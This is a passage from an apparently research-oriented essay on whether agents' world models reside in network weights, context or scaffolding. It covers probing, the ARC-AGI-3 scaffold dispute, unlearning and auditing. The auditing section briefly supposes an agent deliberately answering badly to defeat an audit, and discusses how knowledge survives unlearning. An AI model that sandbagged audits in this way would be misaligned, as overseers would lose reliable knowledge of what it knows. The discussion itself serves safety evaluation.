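Li, Wang and colleagues tested longer sequences by letting agents act inside the trained network's simulation and then replaying their actions in the real environment. In the household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded on average 96% as often as actions the agents chose in the real environment. In the online shop, the average was 67%. For GPT-4o, the shop figure rose from 56% to nearly 100% when the simulation began with real search results. Much of the difficulty was therefore in predicting which products the shop would list.

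The near-perfect scores came from a network trained on these environments. They show that a small network can hold such a model after training, but not that it held one before. The trained network also did well in household layouts and room types absent from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of specific rooms.

Even these predictions relied on the context as well as the weights. In the household and science environments, the context included a full description of the starting state, such as what was inside a closed drawer. The network took the drawer's contents from this description and used its weights to predict the effects of opening the drawer.

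A poor prediction can result from a poor prompt as well as from a lack of knowledge. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed prompt can leave out evidence the prediction depends on. In the grid game, it would be unfair to test the network on when the wall will return if the prompt showed only the latest frame.

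### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also use probes to examine the network's activations instead of its answers. A probe is usually a simple classifier trained to read one fact from the activations, such as whether a drawer is open. To learn about dynamics, researchers have to probe for more than the current state. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), for instance, uses separate probes for facts about the state and for whether a proposed action is valid. Information about which actions are valid covers part of how the environment works, but not what those actions will do.

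*EVOKE* (2026) trains probes to read an action's outcome from the network's activity at the last word of the action, before any result appears. The outcomes come from carrying out actions in text games, including actions that fail. The paper tests the probes on 134 games not used to train them.

The baselines in *EVOKE* show how easily such a probe could seem to work. Many facts stay the same after an action, so always predicting no change gives between 60% and 87% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. A classifier that sees only the action's words scores between 54% and 70%, but it drops to about chance when the test includes only actions that have different outcomes at different points in the same game. A probe therefore has to beat both baselines before its accuracy is good evidence that the network predicts what an action will do.

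Even an accurate probe may read information that the network doesn't use. Researchers test for use with activation patching: they run the network on two similar prompts that describe different states, copy some activity from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes to match. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) applies a strict version, which changes only the part of the activity that the probe reads and counts a change in the prediction as evidence only if it shifts towards what the new value implies.

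In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), which used 120 pairs of prompts with Qwen3-8B, the probes that read the state most accurately failed this kind of test. Patching along the directions they had learned recovered almost none of the effect of patching the whole activation. Directions based on the average difference between states were slightly less accurate for reading the state but recovered most or all of the effect. Even a random direction sometimes allowed a reading well above chance. The network did use information about the state, but mostly not along the directions the most accurate probes had learned.

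### Extraction from behaviour and probes compared

The questioner's procedure from the necessity theorem examines the whole system, while probes examine only the network. The planner in the earlier file agent reads the key's reliability of 0.7 from a file. The procedure recovers this number, but a probe can't because the number isn't in the network.

Probes can also detect information that doesn't show in the agent's behaviour. Suppose a network has seen the key work on 14 of 20 presses, but the agent follows an old note that puts the key's reliability at 40%. The agent's choices would reflect the 40% figure, while a probe might find an estimate near 70% in the network's activations. Patching could then show whether that estimate affects anything the network does.

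Extraction requires only the agent's choices, so outsiders could in principle use it on a system built around a closed network such as GPT-6 Astra. Probing requires access to the network's activations, so independent researchers mostly have to work with open networks, and results for Qwen3-8B may not carry over to Astra.

If the notes file is in the context when the researcher runs the probe, a value of 0.7 decoded from the activations may have come from the file rather than the weights. The researcher needs to repeat the test without the file to tell which.

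### Models that exist only while the context lasts

A network can also build a model from its context. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests this with sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models, which move randomly between hidden states and emit symbols along the way. An ideal observer would keep a belief state, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. In the grid game, the equivalent would be a probability for each possible number of moves before the wall returns.

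The experimenters trained probes on 1,000 positions in each sequence and tested them on the other 4,000. The probes recovered the ideal observer's belief states from ordinary language models better than the control tests did. The result for one process, Mess3, is harder to interpret because a network that tracked only next-symbol probabilities would give a linear probe the same information. The processes involve no actions, so the experiment is evidence that networks track hidden states, but not that they predict the effects of an agent's actions.

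A network that builds such a representation may not be able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that open networks could encode new meanings defined in the context but had trouble using them to predict the next token or to complete a new task called adaptive world modelling. Even the best closed networks it tested were unreliable on that task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked demonstrations change such representations and get networks to use them. Some of the failures may therefore have come from networks not inferring what the task required.

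A model built this way exists in the network's activations while the network runs. The network computes those activations from its weights and context, so they can't contain information about the game that the weights and context don't supply. The facts the agent learned during play are therefore stored in the context, while the ability to turn them into predictions comes from the weights.

Researchers could check this in the grid game. Suppose a probe finds that the wall will return in three moves, and the context includes the frame in which the block stepped on the yellow cell. The researchers could remove that frame, along with any notes or reasoning that mention it, and run the network again. If the count came from the context, the probe should now do no better than guessing, even though the weights haven't changed. If a note with the count is still on disk, the network can rebuild the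 model once the scaffold loads that note.

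## Which claims about the network survive

When an agent does well, people often credit its network with having learned something. GPT-6 Astra's result on *ARC-AGI-3* is a useful case because ARC Prize published scores for the same network in two scaffolds. The best scores were 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, and readers drew very different conclusions from them.

### The dispute over Astra's score

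ARC Prize first planned to keep scaffolds out of its official results. Under the policy in *ARC-AGI-3*, every network got the same short prompt and no tools, and the official leaderboard covered only networks that nobody had specially prepared for the benchmark. ARC Prize compared this to testing a person who walks into its testing centre with no prior knowledge of the games. A developer who has studied the public games can build a scaffold around them, and one who hasn't can still fill a scaffold with strategies for games of that type. In both cases, the score partly measures the developer's intelligence.

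Some software still had to pass the network's earlier replies back to it and decide what to drop when they grew too long, and OpenAI objected to how that software worked. OpenAI trains its networks to keep their private reasoning through a conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way, so it recommends comparing models in tests that use the same settings as those products. It also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the network's training data ends. Sol played in Codex, so this result also reflects the network and its software together, but it makes it less likely that Sol is generally unable to cope with new games.

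OpenAI could also point out that human testers remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize could answer that it told the network, in the prompt, that the entire reply would carry over to the next turn, so the network could write down anything for later use.

François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. Under its current policy, ARC Prize reports two kinds of result separately. The Standard harness compares networks under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows what a network can do with the context management its maker designed. ARC Prize leaves code execution and web search off by default, and each score comes from a single run. The policy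 also caps a run's cost at $10,000, although every Astra run in the published comparison exceeded that.

Some journalists credited the scaffold. The most striking evidence in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also corrected its earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different scaffolds. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) led with the lower score and named the scaffold used for each.

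OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the same 99.9% and 7.8% side by side. A footnote explains that Astra's run used two changed settings, which "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". The announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter.

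TNW's headline is too strong, because the scaffold could not have produced 99.9% with just any network. Replacing Sol with Astra in the Standard harness raised the score by about 55 points, and then changing the harness added another 37. Calculating the gains with the settings changed first requires Sol's score with the two settings, and the closest published figure is its 38.3% on the public games. Using that figure would attribute roughly 30 points to the settings and 62 to the network. The network accounts for more of the rise in either order, though the second calculation is rough because it mixes two sets of games.

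NVIDIA describes its own system more carefully, crediting "system design—not model capability alone" for taking Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. But those two scores also come from different sets of games, and ARC Prize has been inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy calls them harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's scores in the official scaffold, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games, fit the earlier description better.

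### "The network has learned how this environment works"

Astra's weights did not change during any game, so in a literal sense the network learned nothing by playing. Whatever Astra found out was stored in its notes, its retained reasoning or the rest of its context.

The claim could also mean that the weights contained the rules before play began. A good result with an empty context would support this, but a bad one would not refute it, for the reasons given in the discussion of testing the bare network. There is little reason to believe it of Astra, because ARC Prize designed the games to be new and requires companies to retain no data from the semi-private ones. However, ARC Prize acknowledges that some information may leak over time because the games pass through the companies' servers.

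A more modest reading is that the network can work out the rules from its own play, and ARC Prize's results support this well. In the Standard harness, Astra had no program, no human hints and no record of its private reasoning, yet it learned enough from its visible notes and recent play to do well on many unfamiliar games. The claim still needs to state these conditions, because the same network did far better when it could also keep its reasoning. ARC Prize likewise attributes Astra's results with a code sandbox to the model and its tools combined. The human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

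*ARC-AGI-3* notes that a closed network could be using tools on its provider's servers, where ARC Prize can't see them, so even the bare test may not isolate the network. In that case, "the network" means whatever produces the replies, which may include more than one set of weights.

### "The network would do as well with other tools"

Newer results are strong evidence against assuming this. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores in both harnesses for two networks and a Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably from the Provider Adapter, since it is well above the Standard score.

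| Network | Provider Adapter | Standard | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% | 47.7 |

Fable and Argon have almost the same score on these games with the Provider Adapter, but they differ by 31 points in the Standard harness. The leader also changes, from GPT-6.2 Astra with the Provider Adapter to Fable in the Standard harness. Each provider's adapter works differently, so the adapters may explain part of the similarity in the first column. Single runs add some noise, but probably not 31 points.

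A network may also do as well in another scaffold but use far more tokens and time. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that GPT-6 Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

Training can also make a network depend on a particular kind of scaffold. If a company always trains its network with earlier reasoning in view, the training does little to teach the network to write complete notes, which it will need under a scaffold that discards reasoning. This may explain some of the differences in the table, though nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical networks with and without retained reasoning.

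The evidence for this claim therefore has to come from the other scaffolds. If the network scores similarly in five coding scaffolds that all keep the full conversation, that would justify some confidence about a sixth scaffold of that kind. It would be weak evidence about a scaffold that keeps only short notes. For a developer choosing among the three networks above, the more useful column is the one whose scaffold handles memory most like their own.

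### "A model extracted from the agent shows what the network believes"

Richens and colleagues suggest that their extraction procedure could help with safety. To judge whether an agent's plans are safe, people need to predict the results of its actions, but a capable agent may understand its environment better than its overseers do. The procedure could recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices. Its guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes competent at longer goals, so in principle it would work best on the agents that are hardest to oversee.

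Suppose an auditor runs the procedure on a snapshot of an agent in the one-room game, and the agent's notes record that the right key works 70% of the time. The auditor recovers an estimate close to 0.7 and can predict how the system will bet on new questions. This is valuable for safety even though it isn't specific to the network, because the system is what will act.

The result is much weaker evidence about the network's own estimates, because without the notes the network might have a different estimate for the key, or none. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the extraction without the notes, or use the probing and patching described earlier.

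The extracted model also goes out of date when the system changes. Suppose someone edits the note to read 40%, while the real key still works 70% of the time. The auditor asks the agent to bet yes or no on whether the block will move on more than 6 of 10 visits. The old extraction predicts that the agent will bet yes, but it now bets no. Its planner calculates a 95% chance of winning that bet, while the real chance is 35%. An auditor who relied on the old extraction would be wrong about both the agent's choice and its chance of success.

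Other changes affect the audit in different ways:

| Change | What the auditor can no longer rely on |
|---|---|
| The agent edits its notes | Any probability that depended on the edited lines |
| The scaffold compacts the context | Any probability that depended on what it dropped, perhaps without anyone noticing |
| A developer replaces the planner | The error bound, because the new planner may use the same probabilities badly |
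| A live copy of the game updates | Any probability the agent gets from the copy, even if every saved file is unchanged |
| A developer replaces the network | Potentially everything, because the new network may read the notes differently or ignore them |

Under the theorem's conditions, the error bound depends on the failure rate of the whole system, so a change to any part can invalidate the bound even when the extracted probabilities are still correct. After such a change, the auditor can't use the bound until someone shows again that the system is competent.

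Repeating the audit could require many questions. The random environments that Richens and colleagues tested have 2,000 possible combinations of state, action and next state. A full extraction that uses 50 visits and tests every threshold takes 100,000 questions. If the agent's answers switch only once for each combination, the auditor can halve the range of thresholds with each question and needs about 12,000. An agent that writes to its notes several times an hour would easily change them faster than the auditor could repeat the extraction. After a small edit, the auditor could check the affected probabilities first and sample the rest, but would lose the guarantee for those it skipped.

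A complete snapshot is also hard to get. An experimental feature in OpenAI's Codex lets Astra keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows, so an auditor would have to save the whole searchable history as well as the notes. The auditor could save and return encrypted reasoning without being able to read it. But an outsider can't freeze the software on OpenAI's servers, and an update there could change the agent's answers.

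Even a current extraction may miss the rare accidents an auditor most needs to know about, because the error bound can be larger than their probability. The proof also assumes that the agent is trying to succeed. If an agent deliberately answered badly during the audit, the extracted model would reflect those answers, and the theorem would not guarantee its accuracy.

### "Knowledge removed from the weights is gone"

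Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private information from a network by training it further, which researchers call unlearning. The network may stop giving the information while its weights still contain it. To check for this, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained networks on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first group. For information from the networks' original training, this recovered up to 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The retraining didn't include the tested facts, so much of that information must still have been in the weights.

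A more thorough approach is to keep the information out of the weights from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data and trained networks with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtered networks resisted attempts to restore the knowledge, including up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. They were more than ten times as resistant as networks treated with existing methods after training.

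But the filtered networks could still use such information when it appeared in their context, as it would if a search tool retrieved it. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering needs to be one of several defences. The ability to use information from the context also lets a network work on a private codebase it has never seen, so a developer can't easily remove that ability without making the network much less useful.

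Filtering still makes misuse harder. A person or agent has to find the right document, and a network without background knowledge may not know what to search for or notice when a page is wrong. Retrieval probably restores a single fact more easily than a skill that takes many examples to learn. Filtering also still supports the narrower claim that the network can't supply the information from its weights, even after a stated amount of retraining. That claim is reassuring for a network running offline with no documents, but much less so for an agent with a web browser.

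Deleting a file may not remove its information from the system. With the new Codex feature, Astra may be able to find a deleted note's contents in an earlier context window, because those windows remain searchable even when their contents never reached the notes. To check that a system has lost a piece of information, a tester should ask for it with every file and tool connected. Repeating the test with each one disconnected in turn can show where any remaining copy is.

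### "Training moves the scaffold's work into the weights"

*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will end up inside the models that companies sell. Its example is chain-of-thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 to reason in steps. OpenAI later trained networks to reason before answering and released one as o1. In this case, a general habit that helps with many kinds of problem moved into the weights. The example is a short history, however, with no measurement of how much of the prompt's benefit the trained network had absorbed.

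Scores in ARC Prize's basic set-up are more direct evidence. The best network scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in results published in December. The set-up provides no tools and the games are not public, so the newer networks are probably better at working out rules and deciding what to write down, work that scaffolds used to do in part.

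These are general skills, but the scores don't prove that training on scaffolds produced them. The networks differ in many other ways, and companies may have trained some of them on large numbers of similar games. The interface may not have been quite the same for every network either. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude.

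A network's weights can also absorb knowledge specific to one benchmark. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the network's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The prompt contained only numbers and never named the benchmark, but the colours matched those ARC Prize uses. The network had evidently learned the benchmark's format in training. That knowledge could raise its score without making it better at learning an unfamiliar game.

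Fine-tuning can put much more information about an environment into the weights, as it did for the small Qwen network that learned to predict household tasks. Training on an agent's behaviour may not be enough, since Tu's fine-tuned robot controllers still needed their external store.

A researcher could test what training has moved into the network by removing one part of the scaffold before and after training and comparing the drops in score. Suppose removing the notes file lowers an agent's score by 30 points before training and by 5 points after it. If the drop shrinks this much only in the games used for training, the weights have probably absorbed knowledge of those games. If it shrinks just as much in unrelated games, the network has probably acquired a general skill, such as keeping track of hidden facts in its own reasoning. The scores must stay well below 100%, because the notes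 file will also seem to help less if the agent has no room left to improve.

Work can also move out of the network and into the scaffold. Astra's new Codex feature replaces repeated summaries with notes and a searchable history, so the network no longer has to fit everything important into one summary. OpenAI plans to make it the default for Astra. A later network might do better with this feature because it has learned to search well, even if its weights contain no more information about any particular project.

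### What to state before crediting a network

A score should name the network and the scaffold together, as ARC Prize now does for Astra. Before crediting the network with the result, a report should also state:

- the network's version and reasoning effort, and which version of the scaffold ran it
- what the scaffold carried from one call to the next, including any hidden reasoning, and what it discarded
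- which files, programs, search tools and live copies the agent could use, and who wrote them
- whether the network's training data or the scaffold's author could have included information about the test environment
- how many runs the score covers, and whether it is an average or the best of several
- how the same network did with the parts that held information about the environment removed, and how another network did in the same scaffold
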